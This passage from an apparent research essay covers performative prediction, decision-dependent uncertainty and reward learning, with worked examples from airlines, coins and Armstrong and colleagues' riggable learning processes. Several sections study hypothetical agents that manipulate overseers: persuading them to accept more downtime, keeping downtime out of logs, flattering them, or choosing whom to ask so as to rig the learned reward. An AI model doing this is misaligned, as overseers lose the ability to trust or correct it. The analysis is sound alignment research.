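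Finding the worst distribution is an optimization problem inside the main one. Luo and Mehrotra use duality to replace this inner maximization with a minimization that has the same value, so a solver can handle both problems together. But if the set of distributions depends on the decision, the decision multiplies the new variables that duality introduces, and the combined problem is generally not convex.

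Rahimian and Mehrotra examined when this extra difficulty is worthwhile. For their seller of several products, the benefit of modelling the dependence grew with the effect of prices on average demand but hardly changed with their effect on the variance. They explain that average demand directly affects revenue and shortages, whereas the variance mainly affects protection against extreme outcomes. For the company choosing facility locations, a stronger effect on the variance did increase the benefit, though less clearly when demand was already very variable. Modelling the dependence also made the seller's plans less over-optimistic, cutting the average gap between the predicted cost and the cost on fresh data by up to 65 percent.

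Variance matters little in the seller's problem, but it probably matters more under strict constraints, which depend mostly on extreme outcomes. In the downtime example, reducing the standard deviation by an hour raises the limit by about 1.6 hours, while raising the mean by an hour raises the limit by one hour. A designer who modelled an agent's effect on the average of people's tolerance but not on the spread would miss the larger of the two incentives.

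### Whether caution discourages influence

The downtime limit is the mean minus z times the standard deviation, where z grows with the required level of confidence.

| Required confidence | Limit if the deviation is 2 | Limit if the deviation is 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 95% | 6.71 | 8.36 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 5.35 | 7.67 | 2.3 |
| 99.9% | 3.82 | 6.91 | 3.1 |

A stricter requirement lowers the limit, but it also increases the reward for narrowing the uncertainty, which the agent can do by asking honest questions or by getting the designer to accept a falsely small deviation. Nor does a stricter requirement reduce the incentive to persuade, since raising the mean by an hour raises the limit by an hour at every level of confidence. In operations research, where a planner who strengthens a road can't gain by deception, the reward for narrowing is an advantage. Nohadani and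 Sharma recommend proactive control partly because it makes robust plans less conservative.

Caution about the objective can have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, the overseer might want an easy job, worth 10 to the agent, or a hard one, worth 1. An agent that maximizes expected value would give up 1 unit of value to raise the probability of "easy" from 0.5 to 0.9. An agent that judges each option by its worst possible outcome would not, because the hard job remains possible either way. Its worst outcome is 1 if it does nothing and 0 if it raises the probability.

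But if the agent could rule out the hard job completely, its worst outcome would rise from 1 to 10, so it would give up as much as 9 to do so. The agent that maximizes expected value would give up at most 4.5. In this example, worst-case reasoning thus removes the incentive for partial influence and doubles the incentive for complete influence.

Uncertainty about a nudge's effect also discourages the agent from nudging. If the agent knows only that the nudge will leave the probability of "easy" somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, then in the worst case it loses 1 and gains nothing. It would nudge only if the probability were guaranteed to be at least 0.61. A designer could therefore discourage influence by making the ambiguity set grow with the agent's effect on its overseer, but only if the agent had no other way to shrink the set.

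### A reward model on unfamiliar ground

RLHF has a related problem that is easy to confuse with influence. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of a limited number of outputs. As training pushes the language model towards outputs with high predicted reward, it starts producing text unlike anything in those comparisons. The predicted reward keeps rising, but the quality eventually falls.

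Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this mismatch decision-dependent because the policy determines where the reward model has to extrapolate. In their model, though, the target is people's preferences, which stay the same, and the policy only changes which of the reward model's errors matter.

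The two problems call for different remedies, because new feedback can correct an extrapolation error but, after successful influence, only adds evidence for the new preference. Suppose the agent switches to a new kind of downtime and estimates the overseers' mean tolerance for it at 12 hours, when the true mean is 10. Asking the overseers would reveal the error. If the agent had instead persuaded them to accept 12 hours, asking would confirm the estimate.

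Wang, Liu and Blanchet deal with extrapolation by placing an ambiguity set around the learned reward. They minimize the worst-case *regret*, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy under the same reward function, whereas the usual robust method maximizes the worst-case reward. Suppose that three possible answers to a question have predicted rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and that the errors in these predictions add up to at most 2. A policy that maximizes the worst-case reward gives each of the first two answers half the time, because the most harmful error would affect whichever answer it used most. A policy that minimizes the worst-case regret gives the first answer 75 percent of the time and the second 25 percent, which keeps more of the information in the ranking.

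In the experiments, a language model with half a billion parameters was trained against one reward model and scored with another. At its best point, the regret method improved the score by 1.43. GRPO, a common training method without this protection, reached 1.27. Maximizing the worst-case reward was too cautious and reached only 0.79, which was worse than using no protection. Because the judge was a fixed model, the experiments did not test whether the regret method or worst-case maximization would stop a policy from influencing people.

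The ambiguity set grows as the policy moves away from the original language model, but the policy gets no direct credit for shrinking it because each training update treats its size as given. Even if the policy did, it would earn that credit by staying close to the original model, which seems harmless. The incentive would be worse if the set's size depended on how much the overseers disagreed or how unsure they said they were, because the policy could then gain by influencing them to agree or sound confident.

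### Limits learned from people

Researchers already train agents to learn limits as well as rewards. The agent usually has to maximize expected total reward while keeping expected total cost below a threshold. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, an agent uses records of experts' behavior to infer the unstated constraints they obey (Liu, Xu and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). For example, if drivers always take the long way around a field, the agent may infer that it should not drive across.

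Another method, Safe RLHF, learns both a reward function and a constraint from people's preferences. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) objects that both approaches require the designer to separate the task from safety in advance, whereas ordinary preferences mix the two. If an agent learns from mixed preferences, changing one answer could alter both what it aims for and what it is allowed to do.

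A learned limit can be too loose even if nobody has influenced anyone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) examines the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that converts differences in cost into probabilities of preference. The model can rank courses of action correctly and still misjudge how costly they are. Real costs are often lopsided, because a robot that hits one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble. Suppose nine trips out of ten cost 0 and the tenth costs 30. The average is 3, which breaks a limit of 2. A learned model could rank the bad trip last but give it a cost of only 15. The average would then be 1.5, and the policy would look safe. Li and colleagues reduce this error by training the model to give unsafe trips costs clearly above the threshold.

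A limit that is too loose is therefore weak evidence of manipulation. To show influence, a researcher would need evidence that the agent's behaviour changed people's answers. Such influence is possible in Li and colleagues' method. The method starts with preferences collected in advance, which the agent cannot affect, but it continues to learn from people while the agent trains.

Little published work appears to consider agents that influence the constraints they learn. The closest is probably *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information it receives. An agent could tamper with a learned limit in similar ways. The maintenance agent could talk its overseer into accepting more downtime, or it could keep some of the downtime out of the log so that the limit never seems broken.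 The paper proposes designs for agents that have no incentive to tamper with their rewards, however capable they become. Nobody seems to have worked out whether those designs would also protect a limit that the agent learns from the people it affects.

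## The case for decisions that are optimal for the distribution they produce

An agent that plans around its own influence needs a model of that influence, and having that model gives it a reason to use the influence. Both are problems when the agent influences the people who set its goals. A simpler policy is to ignore the influence. The agent collects data, chooses the best decision for those data, then repeats both steps with new data. If the decisions stop changing, they have reached a stable point.

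Many organizations already retrain their predictive models on recent data when the models become less accurate, usually without asking whether the model itself caused the change. The argument for stability is that, under the right conditions, this practice leads to a sensible result, a model that is optimal for the distribution it produces.

### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in reply that some forecast will come true even after everyone has reacted to it, if the reaction is continuous.

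Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast v of a candidate's share of the vote, and some voters react by backing the likely winner. Let R(v) be the share the candidate then receives. If R(v) = 0.3 + 0.5v, a forecast of 50 percent produces a result of 55 percent, but a forecast of 60 percent produces a result of 60 percent. Simon's argument applies to any continuous R, because the graph of R starts on or above the diagonal line R(v) = v and ends on or below it, so it has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

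A machine learning model makes many forecasts at once and may be too simple to get them all right. Let θ stand for the numbers that define such a model, and let ℓ(Z, θ) be its loss on a data point Z. Perdomo and colleagues define the *decoupled performative risk* as the expected loss of one model on the data that another model produces:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(Z, θ′)], where Z follows D(θ)

Here people respond to model θ, while the loss belongs to model θ′. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that it produces itself:

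PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ)

The anticipating optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A model θ is stable if no other θ′ has a lower DPR(θ, θ′), which means that nobody could find a better model by looking at the data θ produces. Perdomo and colleagues call idealized retraining *repeated risk minimization*:

θ_t+1 = the θ′ that minimizes DPR(θ_t, θ′)

A stable model is one that this rule leaves unchanged.

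### Why retraining can settle

Each retraining changes the data, which may make another retraining necessary. The process settles if each change to the model is smaller than the one before.

Suppose the deployed model moves by a distance Δ. The new data distribution then lies within εΔ of the old one, where ε is the *sensitivity*. This is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change, so the slope of the expected loss changes by at most βεΔ. The slope was zero at the old minimum, so it is now at most βεΔ there. The *strong convexity* γ is the least amount by which the slope rises for each unit of distance from the minimum, so the new minimum lies within βεΔ/γ of the old one.

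If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining moves the model less than the last. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the process then converges to a single stable point, and that after k rounds

distance to the stable point ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × initial distance

All of these conditions matter. Suppose that θ can be anything from −1 to 1, that the outcome y is 0.01 × θ, and that the loss is y × θ. The model's influence on the outcome is tiny, and the stable point, 0, is also the anticipating optimum. But for a given y, the loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature to keep retraining near the minimum. If θ starts at any positive value, retraining moves it to −1, then to 1, and it continues to alternate between the two indefinitely.

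### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a biased coin. Each coin is marked X = 1 or X = −1. A model θ forecasts heads with probability 0.5 + θX, but the real probability is 0.5 + μX + εθX, so a more confident forecast makes the coin more biased. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails).

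Let μ and ε both be 0.2. The two kinds of coin mirror each other, so we only need to follow the coins with X = 1. Their real probability of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining sets the next forecast equal to the probability that the current model produces, so the next θ is 0.2 + 0.2θ.

| Model | θ | Forecast | Real probability | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
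| After one retraining | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| After two | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.748 | 0.1886 |
| After three | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.7496 | 0.1877 |
| Stable point | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Anticipating optimum | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The distance to the stable point shrinks to a fifth of its size each time, from 0.25 to 0.05, then 0.01, then 0.002. This matches the formula exactly, because β and γ are both 2 in this example, so εβ/γ is 0.2.

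The forecast at the stable point matches the real probability, whereas the anticipating optimum forecasts heads at 83.3 percent when the real probability is 76.7 percent. This exaggeration makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Compared with the stable point, the unavoidable part of the loss falls by 0.0086 and the exaggeration adds 0.0044, so the optimum's total loss is 0.0042 lower. The exaggeration grows with the forecast's influence on the coin. If ε is 0.29, the optimum forecasts heads at 97.6 percent when the real probability is 83.8 percent, while the stable model correctly forecasts 78.2 percent.

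Retraining would also move θ away from the optimum. Someone who deployed θ = 0.333 would see from the results that the forecasts were too high, lower θ to 0.267, and expect the loss to fall to 0.1789. The loss would instead rise to 0.186, because the milder forecast makes the coins less biased. Further retraining would bring θ back to 0.25.

### What a stable learner can do without

The coin example supports stability for anyone who wants an honest forecaster. The stable forecaster gives up 0.0042 of accuracy but tells the truth, and it never uses the fact that its forecasts affect the coin. Training it requires only the latest data, not estimates of D(θ) for models that nobody has deployed.

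Stability is also easier to check. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains, one can confirm that a model is stable by training on the data it produces and seeing whether the result is the same model. Confirming that a model is the anticipating optimum requires knowing how every other model would perform after people had reacted to it. The survey notes that recording people's real reactions to many different models could be very expensive or even unethical, and its authors know of no study that has done so. This is a strong point in favour of stability when those people are an agent's overseers.

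The optimum can be hard to find even with good information. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under the conditions that make retraining converge, the performative risk can still be shaped like a dome, with its low points at the edges. An algorithm that moves downhill could then end up at the wrong edge.

How much a stable model loses depends on the problem. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss is strongly convex, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every anticipating optimum, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. For the coin, this bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083. The bound shrinks with ε, so a learner with little influence loses little by ignoring that influence. The bound is less reassuring for a system that talks to its overseers all day, because such a system may influence them more.

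### Policies that change their environment

An agent that learns its goals usually acts over many steps, so the argument has to cover more than single forecasts. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) studies an agent whose policy π changes both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Its examples are a recommender system that changes its users' behavior and a self-driving car that changes pedestrians' behavior.

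Let M(π) be the environment that results from deploying π, and let V(π′, M(π)) be the total reward that policy π′ would earn there. Rewards k steps ahead count for g^k as much as immediate ones, where g is a discount factor below 1. A policy is stable if it is the best policy for the environment it produces:

V(π, M(π)) ≥ V(π′, M(π)) for every π′

The anticipating optimum is the policy with the highest V(π, M(π)).

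The two can differ even with one state and two actions. Suppose a policy chooses action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a pays 1/2 − εθ, and action b pays 1/2 + εθ. Whenever θ is above zero, b pays more, so an agent that treats the rewards as fixed will drop a. The stable policy is to choose b every time, which earns a total of (1/2)/(1 − g). A policy that chooses a a quarter of the time earns more:

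(1/2 + ε/8) / (1 − g)

If ε is 0.2, that is 0.525 per step instead of 0.5. The agent accepts a lower reward on a quarter of its steps because doing so raises the reward for b on the others. A farmer makes a similar trade by growing clover on part of the land to enrich the soil for wheat. A farmer who replanned every year based on current yields would stop growing the clover, and would find no sign of a mistake in the next year's yields.

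Convergence is also harder to guarantee than it was for forecasts, because a change in the environment alters which patterns of behaviour are possible at all. Mandal and colleagues add a penalty to the agent's objective, equal to λ/2 times the sum of the squares of the discounted time that the agent spends on each combination of state and action. The penalty encourages the agent to spread its time evenly. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point of this modified problem if

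λ > 12 × S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5S × ε_p) / (1 − g)⁴

S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and of the transition probabilities.

This condition is demanding. With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, and sensitivities of only 0.01 for the rewards and 0.001 for the transitions, λ has to exceed about 266,000. If there are two actions and no reward is above 1, the penalty would be tens of thousands of times larger than the most reward the agent could get, so rewards would hardly affect its behaviour. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty. But the condition offers little assurance about a realistic system.

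Later work has moved in two directions. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats stable policies as a poor substitute for the anticipating optimum and proposes a method for finding that optimum. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, still aims for stability but drops the assumption that the environment responds smoothly. He points out that this assumption is hard to verify and can fail when other agents adapt to the learner, because a small change in the learner's policy may lead them to switch to a completely different response.

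### How an airline can learn to lose money

The coin's stable point is almost as good as its optimum, but a stable point can also be the worst decision available. The best-known case is in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006), which analyses an airline that sells the same seats at a high fare and a low fare. The airline reserves a number of seats, called the *protection level*, for the high fare. It bases this number on past high-fare sales and overlooks that some customers bought cheap tickets only because cheap tickets were available.

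The standard formula, Littlewood's rule, sets the protection level at the quantile of estimated high-fare demand given by 1 minus the ratio of the low fare to the high fare. *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) works through a case with a 60-seat plane. The fares are 400 and 100, so the airline protects enough seats to cover high-fare demand on 75 percent of past flights. Exactly 50 people want to fly each time, and all of them would pay 400 but buy at 100 if they can.

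The airline starts with the best possible policy and protects all 60 seats. All 50 passengers pay 400, so revenue is 20,000. The airline records high-fare demand of 50, so it protects 50 seats on the next flight and offers the other 10 at the low fare. Ten passengers buy those and 40 pay the full fare, so the airline records high-fare demand of 40. Once enough flights have produced that figure, the rule lowers the protection level to 40, and the cycle repeats.

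| Flights | Protection level | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue per flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2 to 4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5 to 16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17 to 64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65 to 256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257 to 1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| From 1,025 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

The process stabilizes when the airline protects no seats for high-fare customers. Nobody then buys a high-fare ticket, so the airline's forecast of no high-fare demand is perfectly accurate, and under its own rule it should continue to protect no seats. By this point it has lost three quarters of its revenue.

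The airline in this example observes every customer who arrives, so better record-keeping would not have helped. The direction of the spiral depends on how many people want to fly. If exactly 60 did, the protection level would stay wherever it started. If more than 60 did, it would climb until everyone paid the high fare. The same mistake about customers can therefore cost the airline most of its revenue or nothing.

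The effect doesn't depend on such simple numbers. In an earlier paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) simulated a plane with 100 seats, random arrivals and fares of 1 and 0.7. A third of the expected customers would buy only low-fare tickets, a third only high-fare ones, and a third either. The best protection level was 95. An airline that wrongly assumed there were no flexible customers, and never updated its estimates, would have chosen 70, a mediocre level. When the airline updated its estimates from sales, the protection level started at 100 and fell to the worst possible value, a much worse decision than if it had never updated them.

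Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee that stable points lie near optima does not cover the airline. The loss behind Littlewood's rule is piecewise linear, so it is not strongly convex. The airline also has a large influence on its data. Over most of the range in Eijken's example, protecting ten fewer seats lowers the recorded demand by ten. More fundamentally, the airline is minimizing the wrong loss, because it assumes that high-fare demand depends only on its customers when it also depends on the airline's own prices. A designer who assumes that an overseer's approval reflects only the overseer's wishes makes the same kind of mistake.

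### Wrong decisions that fit the data

*Newsvendor-type models with decision-dependent uncertainty* (Lee, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2012) extends this analysis to a large class of problems in which the best decision is a quantile of the estimated demand. Newsvendor problems are named after a newspaper seller who has to order copies before knowing how many will sell. The paper gives conditions under which the cycle of estimating and deciding converges. In the limit, the model appears consistent with the observed data, but the decisions can be arbitrarily bad.

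An invented example shows how both can be true. A newsagent buys papers at 25p and sells them for £1, so the best order is the 75th percentile of demand. A bigger pile attracts more buyers, so with q copies on display, demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to q + 10. The newsagent doesn't know this and keeps ordering the 75th percentile of the latest demand. The orders settle at 30 copies, where demand ranges from 0 to 40 and its 75th percentile is 30.

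The expected profit at that point is £11.25 a day. A pile of 100 copies would earn about £29.50, and a pile of 300 about £80. Only the size of the shop limits the shortfall. Yet the newsagent could compare the demand model with the sales records every day for years and find no discrepancy, because the records only cover days with a pile of 30.

To discover the mistake, the newsagent would have to order a quantity that is wrong according to the model. That would cost little at a newspaper stand. Someone who suspected that an AI system had shaped its users' preferences would need a similar experiment, in which the system acted against what those users currently say they want.

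### When there is no stable point

Retraining can also fail to settle because no stable point exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example from the original work on performative prediction. A model outputs a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared difference between θ and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if θ is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

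A forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so retraining changes the forecast to 1. That produces an outcome of 0, so retraining changes it back. The forecast alternates forever, each time with the maximum loss of 1. No other forecast is stable either, because the best forecast for the resulting data is always 0 or 1. A forecaster that anticipated its effect on the outcome would publish 1/2 and have a loss of 1/4.

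Simon's argument fails here because the response jumps at 1/2 and so crosses the diagonal without touching it. Such jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff. Public schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and Farina and Perdomo cite evidence that students just below the threshold are much more likely to graduate than students just above it. An overseer who steps in whenever an AI system's reported confidence drops below 90 percent would create the same kind of jump.

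By choosing at random among several models, Farina and Perdomo recover a weaker form of stability that holds on average. Mandal shows that even this can fail for agents that act over many steps.

### Stability in an agent that learns its goals

In the overseer example, the only stable choice was not to use resources to nudge the overseer towards the easy job. Stability is attractive for value learning because an agent that treats its overseer's wishes as given has no reason to use resources to change them.

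But the result depended on the nudge itself lowering the agent's payoff. The nudge could instead be a side effect of something useful, such as a shorter style of report that saves the agent 0.5 and also makes the easy job sound more appealing. At any fixed odds, the short report is better by 0.5, so the agent uses it, and the chance that the overseer will want the easy job rises to 0.9. Using the short report is now the only stable choice. Stability therefore rules out influence that would lower the agent's payoff at fixed odds, but permits influence that is a side effect of something the agent would do anyway.

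The coin example had the same feature. If every coin received an uninformative forecast of 50 percent, those with X = 1 would land heads 70 percent of the time. The stable forecast raises this to 75 percent and the anticipating optimum raises it to 76.7 percent, so most of the influence remains even when the forecaster has no motive to influence the coin. If heads means that a borrower repays a loan, the stable forecasts also lower the other group's repayment rate from 30 to 25 percent. This could happen if a bank charged higher interest to people it considered risky. Its forecast of 25 percent would be exactly right, even though it had made those borrowers less likely to repay.

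In reinforcement learning, stability may not even remove the motive. A stable policy π is the best one for the environment M(π) when the way the environment responds to each action is held fixed. If the overseer's mood or opinion is part of the environment's state, the agent can still plan to change it. Stability stops the agent from planning around people's reactions to its policy as a whole, such as a gradual loss of trust in systems like it, but not from using flattery that increases its reward within the same conversation. This follows from Mandal and colleagues' definitions, though they do not discuss overseers.

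A training process that ignores a system's influence may still produce a system that takes it into account. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes several ways a system trained to predict could come to choose predictions for their effects. For instance, training might produce a system that searches for whichever prediction will score best. A system trained only on historical data, which it could not affect, might also behave differently once deployed where it can affect outcomes. How often this happens is an empirical question.

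Another difficulty is that the distribution map describes how people respond only once they have finished reacting. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that this can take from hours, for traffic, to years, for loan applicants who slowly work out how a bank's model treats them. A developer who tested a system for stability after a month could approve it while its users' preferences were still changing.

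Even when everyone has finished reacting, there may be several stable points, and which one the learner reaches depends on where it starts. Suppose a developer retrains an assistant to give whichever kind of answer most users prefer, brief or detailed. Before the assistant existed, 55 percent of people preferred detailed answers. But people get used to what they receive, and after some months with either kind, 60 percent prefer that kind. Both policies are therefore stable. If the first version gives brief answers because they are cheaper to produce, most users will prefer brief answers by the next survey, and the developer will see no reason to change.

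Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never give a reason to change the model that produced them. The developer in this example has manipulated nobody and followed the majority at every retraining. But the assistant created the majority it now serves, and no later survey would show that most people had originally wanted more detail.

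## The case for goals that the agent cannot influence

The developer could have avoided this by choosing a target that the assistant could not influence. If the target had been what people preferred before the assistant existed, the assistant would have kept giving detailed answers, whatever people later got used to. Armstrong and colleagues argue more generally that the reward an agent learns should depend on its environment and not on its policy.

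An agent that cannot influence its goal still has to find out what its reward is, and its actions can affect when it learns this, or whether it ever does. In optimization under endogenous uncertainty, this is Type 2 uncertainty, like an oil company's uncertainty about the size of its field.

### What counts as learning

Armstrong and colleagues define learning very broadly. The agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one, and the complete record is a history, h. A *learning process*, ρ, is any rule that gives each reward function R a probability once the history is complete:

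P(R | h, ρ)

The definition of a learning process includes some rules that hardly count as learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, describes an AI that must find out whether people want cake or death. It could write one of the two words on the ground and treat the writing as the answer. That rule fits the definition because it turns histories into reward functions.

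Other rules can look sensible and still fail. Suppose one of two guards tells the truth and the other lies. The AI could work out which guard is honest and, once certain, accept that guard's answer. But if it is nearly certain who is honest, expects to hear "cake", and would find "death" easier to deliver, it does best by never becoming certain. It could also use the delay to take control of the guard. Under a cruder rule, the AI asks one guard at random and accepts the answer. It may well reach the wrong conclusion, but what it learns at least depends on facts about the guards and the people.

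### Two conditions on a learning process

An environment, μ, fully describes how the world would respond to anything the agent did, including what each person would say if asked. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, which gives each possible environment a probability.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η gives probabilities to the reward functions from the environment alone, and the agent learns about its reward only by learning about its environment:

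P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The sum is over all possible environments. Through its actions, the agent affects the history, and therefore the evidence about μ, but it doesn't affect η or μ itself.

*Unriggable* is a weaker condition. After a history h, take the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and call it e(h). The process is unriggable if, at every point in the agent's life, the expected value of this average does not depend on what the agent does next:

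E[e(h) | history so far, π] is the same for every policy π

The same principle applies to ordinary beliefs. Someone who expects that looking at a coin will make them more confident of heads should be more confident already. The principle does not apply to an agent that can turn the coin over before looking, because it can plan to end up believing that the coin shows heads.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse for large enough sets of environments. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guesses that "uninfluenceable" means the agent has no effect in any individual case, while "unriggable" means it has no effect on average.

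### A child, two parents and three priors

A child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent and adopts the answer. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Whether the child can influence the result depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Asking the mother gives | Asking the father gives | The process is |
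|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | Banker or doctor, 50:50 | The same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent 50:50 chance | Banker or doctor, 50:50 | Banker or doctor, 50:50 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the world has already settled the matter, and asking either of them reveals it.

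With independent answers, the child can't steer towards banking on average, because both parents are equally likely to say banker. But there is a one in four chance that the mother would say banker and the father doctor, and then the choice of parent decides the career. No rule η can produce this result. If the child asks the mother and she says banker, the child becomes certain of the banker reward function without knowing what the father would say. So η must assign that function to every environment in which the mother would say banker. Likewise, it must assign the doctor function to every environment in which the father would say doctor. These requirements contradict each other in environments where the mother would say banker and the father doctor. An agent can still exploit a learning process that it can influence but not steer on average, as Armstrong and colleagues show with an agent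 that plays chess.

If the child knows that the parents disagree, the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. The rule "ask a parent and do as they say" is the same in all three cases, so a designer who inspected only the rule could not tell whether it was safe.

### Paying to get the convenient answer

Now suppose that the parents disagree and that asking the mother costs 1, whichever career the child ends up with. The possible scores are:

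| | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both reward functions. But a child who asks the mother becomes a banker and scores 9, while one who asks the father becomes a doctor and scores 1. An agent that maximizes its learned reward therefore asks the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*, when the agent picks a policy that does worse than some alternative under every reward function it might learn. The nudge to the overseer does this too, since it lowers the agent's reward by 1 whether the overseer wants the easy job or the hard one. A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives another example, in which an agent can give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the drug, it sees the person's ecstasy and learns a reward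 function that assigns 5 to giving heroin and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person refuses, and it learns one that assigns −1 to giving heroin and 1 to asking. Asking is better under both reward functions, but the agent gives the heroin because it then receives a reward of 5, whereas asking would give it a reward of 1.

An agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy if another is sure to yield more reward under every reward function it might learn. The reward function it expects to learn on average is the same whatever it does, so the other policy also yields more reward in expectation.

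Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some *relabelling* of its reward functions would make the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another without changing the process. It must also preserve mixtures, so an equal mix of two reward functions becomes an equal mix of their replacements.

The proof constructs the relabelling. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions, a and b, lead the agent to learn different reward functions on average. Call these A and B, and choose replacements that always pay 1 more after b than after a:

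| | Pays after action a | Pays after action b |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement for A | 1 | 2 |
| Replacement for B | −1 | 0 |

Action a leads the agent to learn A's replacement, so it earns 1. Action b leads it to learn B's replacement, so it earns 0. The agent takes action a, although b would have earned it more under both replacements.

The theorem does not imply that every riggable agent will waste reward. In the original example, where asking the mother carried no penalty, the child lost no reward. But the theorem does give a designer a reason to fix the learning process before worrying about the payoffs. The programmer who added 20 to every score under the hard reward function was also relabelling, and that alone reversed the direction in which the agent pushed its overseer.

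### Pointless questions and convenient ignorance

Armstrong and colleagues tested the example on a grid of 12 squares. From the agent's starting point, the father is one square west, the mother two squares east, money one square north, and a stethoscope one square south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function, and every turn subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. Until it visits one, the agent treats the two functions as equally likely.

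The researchers compared this standard agent with a *counterfactual* agent, which pursues the reward it would have learned if it had walked straight to the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct. Both agents learned by trial and error, and the researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

| What the parents will say | Standard agent's best policy | Reward it expects | Correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
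|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Visit the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, banker or doctor | Visit either parent's nearer square, the father's, and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent takes five turns instead of one because it asks a question whose answer it already knows. Under its rule, the banker function is certain only after the mother has spoken, so the agent would credit itself with only half of the 10 if it went straight to the money. Going straight north would save 0.4 under either reward function, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

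In the second case, the agent knows that either parent would send it to the stethoscope, where it could earn at most 0.7, by visiting the father first. If it visits neither parent, it stays officially undecided and can take the money and count half of the 10, but its true reward is −0.1, the penalty for one turn.

When the parents' answers are independent, the standard agent visits the father because he is closer. Half the time the parents agree, and the agent earns 5.2 on average. The other half, it fetches the wrong object and loses 0.3, so its overall average is 2.45. This result depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the father's answer had been the correct one, the agent would have earned 5.2. The first two results are more damaging because the agent wastes effort or ignores a view that both parents share.

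### The reward the agent would have learned

The counterfactual agent is an example of a general method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain the method with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal, but if the goal is whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write that reward itself. The solution is to have the agent maximize the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note is not evidence of what the envelope would have contained otherwise.

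Formally, the designer chooses a default policy and defines η as follows:

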